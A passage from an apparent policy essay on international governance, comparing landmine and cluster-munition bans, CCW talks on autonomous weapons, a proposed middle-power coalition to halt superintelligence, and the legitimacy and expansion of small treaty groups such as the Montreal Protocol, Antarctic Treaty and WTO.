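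Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode act like mines. When CCW members could not agree in November 2006 to negotiate a ban, Norway announced separate talks. In May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin, which the mine-clearance charity MAG describes as inspired by the mine ban. The United States and several other large producers then backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have banned only munitions made before 1980. About 50 states opposed it because it would have given newer cluster munitions legal cover. Since the CCW works by consensus, their opposition blocked the protocol in 2011 and kept it from weakening the stricter treaty.

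The great powers were free to join both bans but chose not to. Their absence let the other states write much stricter rules than the least enthusiastic states would have accepted.

### What outsiders did

Many states outside the mine ban changed their behaviour anyway. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, but only about a dozen still did by the early 2020s, and the legal trade had almost ended. India and Pakistan kept making mines but stopped exporting them. The United States stopped production in 1997. It has used no anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War, apart from a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002.

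The treaty does not explain all of this. The US Congress halted mine exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, though the campaign against mines had already begun and may have influenced both the halt and the treaty. American forces also had other ways to defend a position, so they gave up little.

The pattern with cluster munitions was similar until the war in Ukraine. In 2016 the United States suspended sales of them to Saudi Arabia over their use in Yemen, and the last American manufacturer stopped making them. But in 2023 President Biden began sending old stocks to Ukraine. Neither Ukraine nor Russia had joined the ban, and both were already using the weapons. In November 2024 Biden agreed to send anti-personnel mines too, although Ukraine had promised never to acquire them when it joined the mine ban.

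Several members have since left the bans. Lithuania withdrew from the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the mine ban, citing the security situation in their region, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Russia, which never joined, has used mines widely in Ukraine. The mine ban does not let a country at war leave until the war ends, so Ukraine told the UN it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty doesn't allow either. Lebanon, Tonga and the Marshall Islands joined the mine ban, bringing membership to 162, but the Marshall Islands has no army, unlike the countries that left, which have borders to defend.

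Landmine Monitor, an annual report by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, found that five governments had recently laid mines: Russia, Myanmar, Iran, North Korea and Ukraine. Four of them are among the roughly 35 states outside the treaty. Most states outside the treaty were therefore not laying mines, but most of them were also not fighting a war in which mines would have helped.

Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the most since 2020. That total is weak evidence about the withdrawals because half of it comes from Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, and many of Syria's victims were civilians returning home after the war.

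### Autonomous weapons under a consensus rule

In 2013 CCW members agreed to start discussing lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human decisions. Ten years later they asked a group of government experts to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Netherlands, which chaired the group, wrote a draft and kept revising it. In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiations, and a year later more than 70 did.

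That month, the experts agreed on a text defining the weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called it a first step towards treaty talks, but Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, thought the text was heavily watered down.

Outside the CCW, a large majority of states supported rules. In 2023 the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee backed its first resolution on these weapons by 164 votes to 5, with the United States in favour. On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations on an instrument, as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. This time the United States voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Almost as many states voted for negotiations in 2026 as had voted for the 2023 resolution,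 which mainly asked for a report on states' views.

CCW members held their review conference in Geneva the next month. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over the EU's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whom Deen (2026) quotes in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Delegates spent the whole week in informal talks to get around the veto. The committee chair had proposed negotiating a protocol, the CCW's binding form of agreement, by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced what happened to the wording:

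| When | What the draft told states to do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, 19 November | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly to restate existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
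| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

States accepted the last version. They can still produce a binding protocol, but any member can block it. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

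Russia was the most stubborn of several opponents. The United States had proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. Brazil, Ireland, Austria and Belgium wanted a treaty but softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

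Trump and Xi reached their Shenzhen understanding on military AI on Thursday of that week. Because it has no published text, it constrains the United States much less than a protocol would.

### The argument for leaving again

Løvold concludes that states serious about addressing these weapons must now look outside the CCW. Rauf is more cautious and thinks a separate process like Norway's depends on whether the talks in 2027 and 2028 produce anything, and on whether the majority is willing to act.

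Governments could also use the General Assembly, where a majority can adopt a treaty. They did this with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus, and days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3.

A separate treaty could set a clear standard before most armies depend on autonomous weapons. Activists told ABC News that some drones have already struck targets independently, but that widespread use has not begun. Governments may find it easier to give up a weapon before their military plans depend on it. In 1995 CCW members banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all accepted the ban.

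An autonomous weapons treaty would probably have a weaker membership than the mine ban, which Britain, France, Germany and Japan all signed in 1997. If Britain and Japan stayed out, along with the United States, Russia, Israel and South Korea, the treaty would bind few of the main developers. Violations would also be harder to prove. Deminers can often identify the maker of a mine, but a drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one with a human operator. Campaigners could struggle to shame a government that claimed a person had approved the strike.

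### A middle-power coalition against superintelligence

A group of researchers has proposed that middle powers go much further and try to stop every country, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. They argue that middle powers can neither compete in the race nor stop it alone. Without a coalition, a middle power would have to ally itself with one superpower and hope that the superpower could control its AI and would respect its allies' independence after winning.

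The proposal needs a separate set of rules for checking that nobody is building superintelligence, such as those Scher and colleagues drafted for a coalition led by the United States and China. It adds a way to pressure states into accepting those rules when neither superpower has agreed to them. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. As an outsider moved towards more dangerous research, members would jointly escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they would claim a right of self-defence, on the grounds that such research was equivalent to an imminent armed attack.

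The agreement would take effect once its signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population. This threshold would let governments sign without provoking a superpower before enough others had signed. A similar threshold could help a climate club pass its tipping point.

The two conditions require different members. The EU, Britain and Japan together have about a quarter of the world's GDP but only about 8 percent of its people. They could reach the population threshold by adding India, or several large developing countries such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. A group of rich democracies could not start the agreement alone, so developing countries would have bargaining power over its terms.

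### What middle powers can withhold

Middle powers control several things that AI companies need, though each has limits as a source of pressure.

| Source of leverage | Who has it | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | The Netherlands and Japan | Installed machines keep working for a time, and ASML needs American parts |
| Advanced chips and memory | Taiwan and South Korea | Both rely on the United States for their defence |
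| Customers for AI services | The EU, India, Japan and others | Their own companies would lose the best models |
| Minerals | Australia, Chile, Indonesia and others | China refines much of the supply, and buyers can stockpile |

Taiwan, the home of TSMC, could do the most damage to American AI companies, but it is also among the governments least able to risk a dispute with the United States. Even a complete halt to new chips would mostly slow the leading AI states rather than stop them, since developers could keep getting more out of their existing chips with better algorithms.

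Forethought, a research group, would use the same leverage differently. It suggests that liberal democracies with influence over AI help the United States beat China and take advantage of its need for their help. This would be less likely to provoke retaliation and would give Washington more reason to bargain. But it would speed up one side of the race, whereas the coalition is meant to stop both.

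### Pressure on one member at a time

The proposal relies on members sharing the cost of retaliation. A critic objected that the United States could pressure them one at a time and make early defection attractive. Suppose American tariffs would cost a ten-member coalition 30 in total. If the tariffs fell evenly, each member would lose 3. If the United States aimed them all at one member, that member would lose 30, and the other nine would each have to pay it 3 to spread the loss equally. Members that act at the same moment therefore share the cost only if they also agree to compensate any member the United States singles out.

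A co-author of the proposal accepted the criticism and said the group had not had time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, but he mainly replied that the coalition would need leaders deeply convinced of the danger. It would be hard to buy off a government that expected even the best outcome of superintelligence to end its country's independence in all but name.

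The reply is reasonable, but few governments have shown the conviction it assumes. Heavy penalties for leaving could also discourage governments from joining. Many of the countries with the most leverage depend on American military protection, and Japan, South Korea and all NATO members have stayed out of the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The critic's other objection was about timing, because sanctions deter a government less as its chance of winning the race rises. Suppose a government values winning at 100 and expects sanctions to cost it 20. If it sees a 10 percent chance of winning, the race is worth only 10 and the sanctions should deter it. If it sees a 40 percent chance, the race is worth 40 and it will accept the sanctions. The proposal acknowledges that economic pressure works best early and that later pressure might have to include military threats, but those threats would be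 against states with nuclear weapons.

### Why landmines were an easier case

The mine ban most influenced states that had not joined it when mines were worth little to them. A government could stop exporting mines without fearing that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, and photographs of injured children made continued use embarrassing. Even some members, including Finland and some of its neighbours, withdrew from the ban when they decided they might need mines against Russia.

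Frontier AI is much more valuable to the two leading states, and each worries that the other will get ahead. Most of the harm a ban would prevent is also in the future, so campaigners have fewer victims to point to. Disapproval from other countries is therefore unlikely to stop either government, though it might discourage narrower uses with little military benefit.

Members of the middle-power coalition could back their disapproval by withholding machines, chips and access to their markets, leverage that the landmine campaign lacked. It is doubtful that governments would use this leverage while the most important suppliers rely on one of the states they would have to confront. The coalition might achieve more with smaller demands. A threat to slow deliveries of chipmaking equipment would be more believable if the coalition demanded inspections, or a seat in the talks between Washington and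 Beijing, than if it demanded that the United States give up its lead.

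## Whether a small group may decide for others

The middle-power coalition would enforce its ban on countries that had never accepted it, as would MIRI's. Many people would object to this even if it worked. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect them.
2. Decisions about frontier AI affect everyone.
3. So a few states may not make those decisions alone.

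The first premise, known as the all-affected principle, is too broad. If Brazil subsidises its coffee farmers, farmers in Vietnam may earn less, but few people think Vietnam should vote on Brazil's budget. A narrower version covers only decisions that put people's lives or basic freedoms at risk. *Climate justice and informal representation* describes a standard approach, which is to identify who is affected and who is "owed some measure of control", and then decide how to represent those people effectively and fairly. The principle also doesn't specify how much say people should have, which could be a chance to comment, a vote or a veto. Hardly any institution gives a veto to everyone it affects.

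The principle is about giving people a say, but international forums give seats to governments. A dictator's vote gives his subjects no say, and in the UN General Assembly Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion. A universal forum therefore satisfies the principle less well than it seems to. A deal between only the United States and China would do much worse, because they have about a fifth of the world's people, and the other four fifths would have no say even if everyone in both countries approved.

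Whether the second premise is true depends on the decision. Training a model that might escape human control could endanger everyone. An agreement between two governments to compare their testing methods affects hardly anyone else, and the governments need nobody's permission to make it. Restraining oneself also differs from restraining others. If ten countries limit their own companies, people elsewhere may lose access to some products, but the ten countries have not told those people what to do.

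Even if both premises are true, the conclusion leaves out what happens while governments wait for universal agreement. AI companies keep training models, and most of the world has no say in that either. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 2 percent a year, a small group could halve it now, and a universal agreement would take ten years. If the group waited, the chance of a catastrophe over the decade would be 18 percent, compared with about 10 percent if it acted, and many of the victims would be people in the countries it had waited to include.

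This is a strong reason to act early, but not to keep others out permanently. The group could adopt its rule now and let other states help revise it later, perhaps through the UN's Global Dialogue. The argument fails if the small group's rule does not reduce the risk.

### Buchanan and Keohane's standard

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane looked for a standard of legitimacy that existing institutions could meet. They rejected three common standards.

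One view is that an institution is legitimate if states consent to it. Buchanan and Keohane replied that the consent of a government that abuses its own people cannot make an institution legitimate, and that requiring every state's consent would give tyrannies a veto. Defenders of the requirement say it protects weak states from strong ones. Buchanan and Keohane thought weak states had more to fear from strong states acting outside institutions than from strong states dominating those institutions.

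The second answer counts only the consent of democracies. Buchanan and Keohane found this answer much more plausible than the first, and they presumed that an institution was illegitimate if it lacked the continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies. But they did not think such consent was enough. A small democracy can hardly refuse to join the WTO, so its consent is not fully voluntary. Democracies also answer to their own voters, who tend to be richer than the people in other countries affected by the rules.

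The third answer is global democracy, which they thought was impossible for the foreseeable future, partly because there is no worldwide political community to hold an institution to account.

They proposed three tests instead:

- *Minimal moral acceptability.* The institution does not persistently violate basic human rights.
- *Comparative benefit.* It provides something states could not otherwise get, and no feasible alternative would do significantly better.
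- *Integrity.* Its conduct broadly matches its stated goals and procedures. They cited research showing that the IMF in the 1990s was more lenient with borrowers that had powerful patrons.

The more of these tests an institution passes, the stronger its claim to legitimacy. It need not be perfectly just, since people disagree about what justice requires and progress towards justice depends on working institutions. But outsiders must be able to get the information they need to judge the institution, and to dispute whom it answers to. The World Bank, for example, was highly accountable, but mainly to its biggest donors.

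By this standard, the number of members matters less than how they behave. Amodei's coalition of democracies would do well on democratic consent, but it could easily neglect people in poorer countries. MIRI's two-member council would start without the consent of any democracy except the United States, so its claim to decide for others would rest heavily on preventing a catastrophe that nobody else could prevent. Both would have trouble with openness. A council that lowered the limit on training because of a new algorithm could not publish the algorithm, so outsiders would struggle to check whether the lower limit was necessary or just protected the members' lead. Independent inspectors from non-member states could help them check.

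### Eckersley's climate council

The political theorist Robyn Eckersley was more critical of small groups. In 2012 she called exclusive minilateralism "elitist, procedurally unjust, self-serving" (quoted in Huseby, Hovi and Skodvin, 2024, *Protecting Future Generations Through Minilateralism*). She also expected it to thwart the principles of justice in the UN climate convention. But she thought climate change was itself unjust to its victims, so faster ways of reducing the danger deserved careful consideration.

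Her solution was an inclusive small group. Falkner describes her plan for a Climate Council of eight to 23 members, chosen from "the most capable, the most responsible and the most vulnerable". The council would negotiate a deal and then submit it to all the parties to the climate convention. Brazil's President Lula has since backed the idea, asking governments to consider a UN Climate Council, according to United Nations University (2025).

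Falkner doubted that such a council could satisfy both sides. Adding the victims of climate change would bring the main disputes of the full talks into the council. Developing countries would still resist any attempt to force the council's decisions on the full membership. The great powers might not want the privilege either, because they mostly wanted freedom to set their own targets.

An AI council would have the same problems, and it would also be much less clear which countries are most vulnerable. Rising seas make it fairly obvious that Tuvalu is among the countries most vulnerable to climate change. For AI, countries with weak cyber defences have a good claim, but so do countries whose workers AI might replace, and a loss of control over AI would threaten everyone. Governments would need to agree on a way of choosing, such as letting each region elect a member.

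### When penalties for staying out are fair

Eckersley's main complaint was about exclusion. Huseby and colleagues reply that a climate club can be open to any country willing to pay the membership fee, such as spending 1 percent of national income on cutting emissions. They think the harder moral problem is the club's use of penalties to make reluctant countries join. They adapt Buchanan's later work and argue that even penalties can be legitimate under five conditions:

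- *Human rights.* Penalties must not endanger basic rights where the club can reasonably avoid it. Rich members may have to carry more of the cost so that poor outsiders do not.
- *Benefit.* The club must substantially improve on what the UN process would achieve without it, after allowing for any damage it does to that process.
- *Integrity.* Members must do their own fair share.
- *Proportionality.* The penalty must fit the outsider's failure to contribute.
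- *Fair procedure.* Members must justify the fee publicly and revise it periodically, and rich members must not dominate the discussion.

Only the second condition is strictly necessary. They give the unlikely example of Russia, China and Iran agreeing to disarm substantially and placing mild sanctions on nuclear powers that refused to join. They think it would be odd to call this club illegitimate just because its members were not democracies.

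Under their test of proportionality, if an outsider's fair share is $5 billion a year and it spends $2 billion on cutting emissions, a proportionate penalty would be $3 billion, which would make it pay as much as a member. The EU's carbon border charge does better on this test than Nordhaus's tariff because it gives credit for carbon prices already paid. Nordhaus's tariff is the same for an outsider that has done half its share as for one that has done nothing.

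Penalties must also end once the country joins, and the club must publish the rules for them in advance. Huseby and colleagues require a much stronger justification for measures that directly violate a country's sovereignty, such as seizing its resources. They see fewer problems with penalising members that break the club's rules, since members have consented to them.

The weak point in their account is that the members decide what counts as a fair share, after a discussion that should ideally also produce terms acceptable to future members. The countries facing the penalty need not take part, so the club is judging a dispute in which it has an interest. An independent panel could set the maximum penalty, but a club would have to be willing to accept its rulings.

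Proportionality would forbid some penalties in current proposals for AI agreements. A country that trains no frontier models already complies with a training ban, even if it never signs. Refusing to buy its ordinary AI services would punish it for not joining rather than for causing danger. If it started a dangerous training run, the case for sanctions would be much stronger, but disabling its data centres would still have to meet the higher standard for violating sovereignty.

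### What people think of small groups

The public may still reject a group that meets all of these conditions. *Minilateralism or the UNFCCC?* (Gampfer 2016) tested support for climate clubs among nationally representative samples in the United States and India. It used conjoint experiments, in which respondents evaluated proposals whose features varied at random, to estimate how much each feature mattered. The features included the share of emissions covered, benefits for members and sanctions on outsiders.

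Small-group approaches by themselves tended to get little support, but support rose with certain designs, especially those that combined benefits for members with sanctions on non-members. The penalties that trouble philosophers therefore seem to make clubs more popular, at least in two countries that would probably be members. The experiments cannot show how people in a penalised country would react.

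Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022), in *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, later tested whether people are more willing to pay for climate policy when other countries act too. In April 2019 they surveyed 2,000 adults in each of France, Germany and Britain, asking some about a carbon tax in their own country alone and others about one that "other major economies" would also adopt.

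| What people read about the tax's effect | Own country alone | With other major economies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% approved | 59% approved |
| It would avoid most of the damage | 57% approved | 62% approved |
| It would avoid only a little of the damage | Almost no difference | Almost no difference |

People also thought the costs would be shared more fairly if other countries took part. In a second experiment, which added about 2,000 Americans, support fell by 17 percentage points when the cost to households in the respondent's own country was high rather than low. Cost therefore affected support more than other countries' participation did. The survey has some relevance to the case for universal agreements, but "other major economies" could mean a group of ten or twenty. It shows that people prefer acting with other countries to acting alone, but it doesn't show that they want every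 country involved.

Officials have mixed views of climate clubs. Falkner and colleagues interviewed 24 diplomats, policymakers, researchers and UN staff in 2020, and 17 had not heard of them. One thought a small group was a great idea if it covered 80 percent of emissions. Others worried that a strict club would benefit its members without helping the climate, or would distract from UN talks. The sample was too small to show how common these views are.

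Surveys on AI more often ask whether people want rules than which countries should write them. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed about 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and roughly three quarters wanted international laws on AI. Those people might be equally happy with a treaty among ten countries or 190. A more useful survey would describe the same rule to everyone, vary only which countries had made it, and include people in countries that had no part in making it.

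### How the Copenhagen Accord became UN policy

The Copenhagen Accord is a good test of whether such doubts matter, because nearly all governments later accepted much of what a small group had written. Denmark, the host, concentrated on the major emitters from the start, according to *Copenhagen and the consequences*. In the last days of the conference in December 2009, leaders and ministers from fewer than 30 countries worked on a draft. The group included vulnerable countries such as the Maldives and Bangladesh, but the other governments had not chosen it to represent them. The United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa then settled the final disputes among themselves.

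President Obama and the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, spoke publicly about a deal before the full conference had seen the text, which infuriated many delegates, according to Third World Resurgence, a magazine critical of the Copenhagen Accord. Tuvalu, Venezuela, Bolivia and Cuba rejected the Accord that night, Stabroek News reported in *Some poor nations slam accord* (2009). Sudan also opposed it. Most negotiating groups wanted to adopt it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), but adoption required consensus. After a night of argument, the conference agreed only to "take note" of the Accord, which left it with no formal status as a UN decision. More than 100 governments then chose to associate themselves with it.

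The critics called the process undemocratic, and some thought the Accord would do little to stop global warming. Defenders pointed to concessions on both sides. *The Copenhagen conference*, a post-mortem by the lawyer Daniel Bodansky, notes that rich countries offered significant new money, while developing countries agreed for the first time to list their climate policies in an international document and accept some international review.

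Much of the Accord then entered two agreements open to all parties, reached in Cancún in 2010 and Paris in 2015.

| | Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Cancún, 2010 | Paris, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming limit | Below 2°C | Below 2°C, with a review of whether to aim for 1.5°C | Well below 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C |
| Emissions | Countries choose their own pledges | The conference took note of those pledges | Countries choose their own pledges and update them every five years |
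| Money from rich countries | Nearly $30 billion for 2010–2012, and $100 billion a year by 2020 | The same | $100 billion a year until 2025, then a higher goal |
| Checking | Some international review | More detailed rules for review | One reporting system for all, with flexibility for poorer countries |

In Cancún only Bolivia objected, and the Mexican chair ruled that consensus did not require unanimity. Delegates had praised her for running open talks. Many governments had probably objected more to how the great powers produced the Accord than to what it said. But negotiators had also had another year to fill in the details, and many feared that a second failure would discredit the UN talks. The United States had also withheld climate aid from Bolivia and Ecuador after they opposed the Accord, which may have made other poor countries more careful. That penalty is hard to defend by Huseby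 and colleagues' standard, since neither country was a large emitter.

### Whether resentment lowers compliance

The Accord's poor reception delayed the countries that drafted it by about a year and lost them some goodwill. It had little direct effect on emissions, because the countries that rejected the Accord produced only a small share of them. The clearest failure to keep its terms was by the rich countries that had helped draft it. By the OECD's count, they did not reach the promised $100 billion a year in climate finance until 2022, two years late.

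*Legitimacy in an Era of Fragmentation* (Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen and McGee, 2013) examined three other small climate groups: the Asia-Pacific Partnership, the Major Economies Meetings and the G8's climate talks. All three were significantly less legitimate than the UN convention, but powerful countries still used them to shape what others expected from climate policy. The paper also noted that nobody had studied in detail how the legitimacy of such groups affected their results.

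There is little causal evidence on whether governments comply more with rules they consider fair. Surveys measure approval, but a government can comply with a rule that its voters dislike. Comparing institutions doesn't isolate the effect of fairness either, because the groups that outsiders resent often have the most powerful members, who can punish refusal. Countries without a seat on the Basel Committee followed its banking rules, and most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept their promises despite their grievances over nuclear inequality. Those governments might have complied more fully, or accepted more inspections, if they had considered the rules fair.

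Buchanan and Keohane argue that moral support can keep an institution going when self-interest changes or threats stop being credible. If they are right, outsiders' resentment would matter more for some AI rules than others. A group that controls the supply of chips can hold back a resentful government for a while, but it has far less power over whether that government reports a dangerous model, searches for hidden data centres or keeps cooperating once it can make its own chips.

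## How closed agreements open to new members

Admitting outsiders may make them less resentful, but new members can use their votes to weaken the rules. In 1996 Downs, Rocke and Barsoom did not know whether governments must choose between deep cooperation and broad membership. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), they proposed a way to get more of both. They noted that most multilateral organisations start small and grow, and that the order in which states join affects how deeply they cooperate. If the most ambitious states write the rules and then admit the others from most to least ambitious, this can produce a deeper agreement than if all the states had started together.

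Suppose five states would prefer emissions cuts of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and any change to the agreed cut needs a two-thirds majority. If all five start together with no cut and raise it step by step, they stop at 20 percent, because going further needs four votes and only three states want to. If the three most ambitious states start alone, they need only two votes and reach 40 percent. The other two can then join without undoing this:

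| Stage | Votes needed for a change | Members that want a weaker rule | Agreed cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three founders | 2 of 3 | 1 | 40% |
| The fourth state joins | 3 of 4 | 2 | 40% |
| The fifth state joins | 4 of 5 | 3 | 40% |

The same five states with the same voting rule end up with twice the cut. This happens only if the last two states value membership enough to accept a 40 percent cut. It also depends on the two-thirds rule, because under a simple majority the three less ambitious states would lower the cut to 30 percent once they had all joined.

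The weak point is that late joiners have to accept rules they did not write. In the example, three of the five members end up wanting a weaker rule and cannot get one. Something similar happened in the European Community. On 30 June 1970, the day it opened membership talks with Britain, Ireland, Denmark and Norway, its six members agreed to give their fishing boats equal access to one another's waters. The applicants had much richer fishing grounds than the six and won only temporary exceptions. Norwegian voters rejected membership in 1972, partly because of fishing. Britain joined, but its fishermen were still complaining about the policy when the country voted to leave in 2016.

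Late joiners may object less to a rule if the founders have already shown that it works. In *The Case for Climate Clubs*, Victor thought the strongest argument for clubs was that they could develop solutions to hard problems for other countries to adopt. He wanted small groups designed to grow, with the UN talks continuing alongside them.

### How the ozone treaty reached every country

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of a small agreement that eventually included every country. About two dozen governments signed it in September 1987. They agreed that by the end of the 1990s they would halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty required ratification by 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption, and it took effect in January 1989.

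The Montreal Protocol used a trade ban to give outsiders a reason to join. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990. In 1993 they stopped selling CFCs to non-members and stopped buying refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from them. A country without a CFC factory therefore had to join to keep its supply, and a country that exported refrigerators had to join to keep selling them to members. Non-members that could prove they were meeting the protocol's limits were exempt, so the ban penalised pollution rather than refusal to sign. It therefore fits Huseby and colleagues' test of proportionality better than a uniform tariff does.

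Many developing countries still hesitated. China and India had used few CFCs, but they expected hundreds of millions of their people to buy refrigerators, and they objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. The protocol already let developing countries with low consumption meet its deadlines ten years late. In 1990 members added a fund, financed by rich countries, to cover the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. It began with $160 million for three years, and members promised up to $80 million more if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries hold half of the 14 seats on the fund's governing committee.

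It is hard to tell whether the ban or the money did more, because they came within a few years of each other. South Korea's case suggests that the ban mattered, since the country exported electronics and refrigerators and joined in 1992 without relying on the fund.

The protocol became stricter as more countries joined, partly because evidence of the damage improved. In 1990 members agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 the industrialised countries moved their deadline forward to 1996. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers, and the result binds even those that voted against. Since the 1990 changes, that vote has had to include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. Developing countries could therefore block new demands if they voted together, but could not undo the old ones by themselves.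 By 2009 every UN member had joined.

### Why CFCs were easier than AI

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the replacements. Some replacements were very cheap. Many electronics makers, for example, found that water-based cleaning worked just as well as CFCs on circuit boards. The United States also had an unusually strong reason to act first. Using American government figures, Barrett estimated that halving CFC use would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.3 trillion in benefits, mainly from fewer skin cancers, even if no other country cut its use. This made the founders a privileged group in Olson's sense.

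AI chips also come from a few companies, so a ban on supplying outsiders could work similarly. But developers have no cheap substitute for training frontier models, and both leading AI states want to stay ahead. AI would be much more like CFCs if researchers found a safe training method that worked almost as well as the dangerous ones.

Copying the ten-year delay in an AI agreement would be dangerous. Damage to the ozone layer built up slowly, and most developing countries used few CFCs to begin with. But the number of chips needed for a dangerous training run can fall so quickly that a new member could do serious harm during even a short delay. An AI agreement could apply its training limits at once and give new members extra time only to build their inspection and reporting systems.

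Scientists can also detect secret CFC production from far away. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although no country had declared any production. They used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. A secret AI training run releases nothing that drifts across a border, so neighbouring countries could not detect it in a similar way.

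### Earning a vote in Antarctica

Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. They set aside competing territorial claims, banned military activity on the continent and kept it open for science. Any UN member can join, but it gets a vote only if it carries out substantial research there, for example by building a station. Under this form of graduated membership, the founders keep their votes permanently, while later members keep theirs only as long as they continue their research. By 2025, 29 of the 58 members could vote.

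Malaysia challenged this arrangement in 1982, when its prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, told the UN General Assembly that Antarctica should belong to the whole world. Malaysia put the subject on the Assembly's agenda the next year. The voting members were negotiating rules for mining there at the time, which made outsiders suspect that a few countries meant to divide up Antarctica's resources.

The group responded by giving votes to India and Brazil in 1983 and to China and Uruguay in 1985, and by letting non-voting members attend its meetings as observers. In 1991 it agreed to ban mining. The General Assembly last debated Malaysia's challenge in 2005, and Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 as a non-voting member.

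Admitting large developing countries deprived Malaysia of potential allies. But the mining ban also left outsiders with much less to fight over, and the immediate cause of the ban was Australia and France's turn against the mining rules. The new members' votes therefore only partly explain why opposition from outsiders weakened.

The Antarctic Treaty's research requirement is clearer than most entry tests, but the voting members still have to agree that an applicant has met it. Russia and China have held up Canada's recent request for a vote, and other members have held up a request from Belarus. Neither country had a vote by 2025.

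An AI agreement could likewise give votes to countries that run a competent testing institute or pay for inspections. This would encourage members to contribute, but it would favour rich countries. The research requirement for Antarctica excludes no local population because the continent has no permanent residents, but AI affects people in many countries that could not afford to qualify.

### What newcomers pay at the WTO

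The WTO's founding treaty leaves the terms of joining to negotiation instead of setting a fixed test. Any member can ask the applicant for concessions, such as lower tariffs on a particular crop, and the applicant must extend each concession to all members. The applicant can ask for little in return beyond the access members already give one another. Suppose joining is worth 10 to a country, and nine members each demand a concession that reduces that value by 1. The country will still join, but it keeps only a tenth of the gain.

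China negotiated for 15 years before it joined the WTO in 2001. It agreed to give up nearly all its export taxes, which most founding members were free to keep. For 12 years, other members could restrict surges of imports from China more easily than surges from elsewhere. When China limited exports of rare earths and other minerals, the WTO ruled against it in 2012 and 2014, partly because of promises that founding members had never made. Cambodia, one of the poorest members, promised when it joined in 2004 to keep every farm tariff at or below 60 percent, while the United States and the EU kept some farm tariffs well above 100 percent.

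None of the 38 countries that have joined the World Trade Organization since 1995 has left, so unequal terms have not caused members to quit, much as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China also removed its restrictions on minerals after losing cases over them. Some governments may even have wanted strict terms, because reformers could use them to overcome opposition at home.

The GATT had been easier to join. A former colony could join with the support of the country that had ruled it, without offering new concessions, and more than 60 did so. The GATT's growth from 23 founders to most of the world is therefore weaker evidence that outsiders will accept demanding terms than it appears to be.

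### Choices for founders

Founders can decide how open their group will be before anyone applies. The main choices are:

- *Published or discretionary criteria.* An outsider that knows the criteria can work towards meeting them. Discretion lets members keep out a country that passes the test on paper but might pass technology to others, but it also lets them favour their friends.
- *Who can veto entry.* If every member must consent, one can block a qualified applicant over an unrelated dispute, as China has done to India in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in India's view. A two-thirds vote would reduce this risk, though members might share fewer secrets with a country they had voted against.
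- *Observer status.* Observers can object to a draft before members settle it, and they learn what joining would involve. Groups that handle sensitive information could open some of their meetings and close others.
- *Phased duties.* Extra time helps countries that lack money or trained staff. It suits duties such as writing laws better than limits whose breach could cause a catastrophe.
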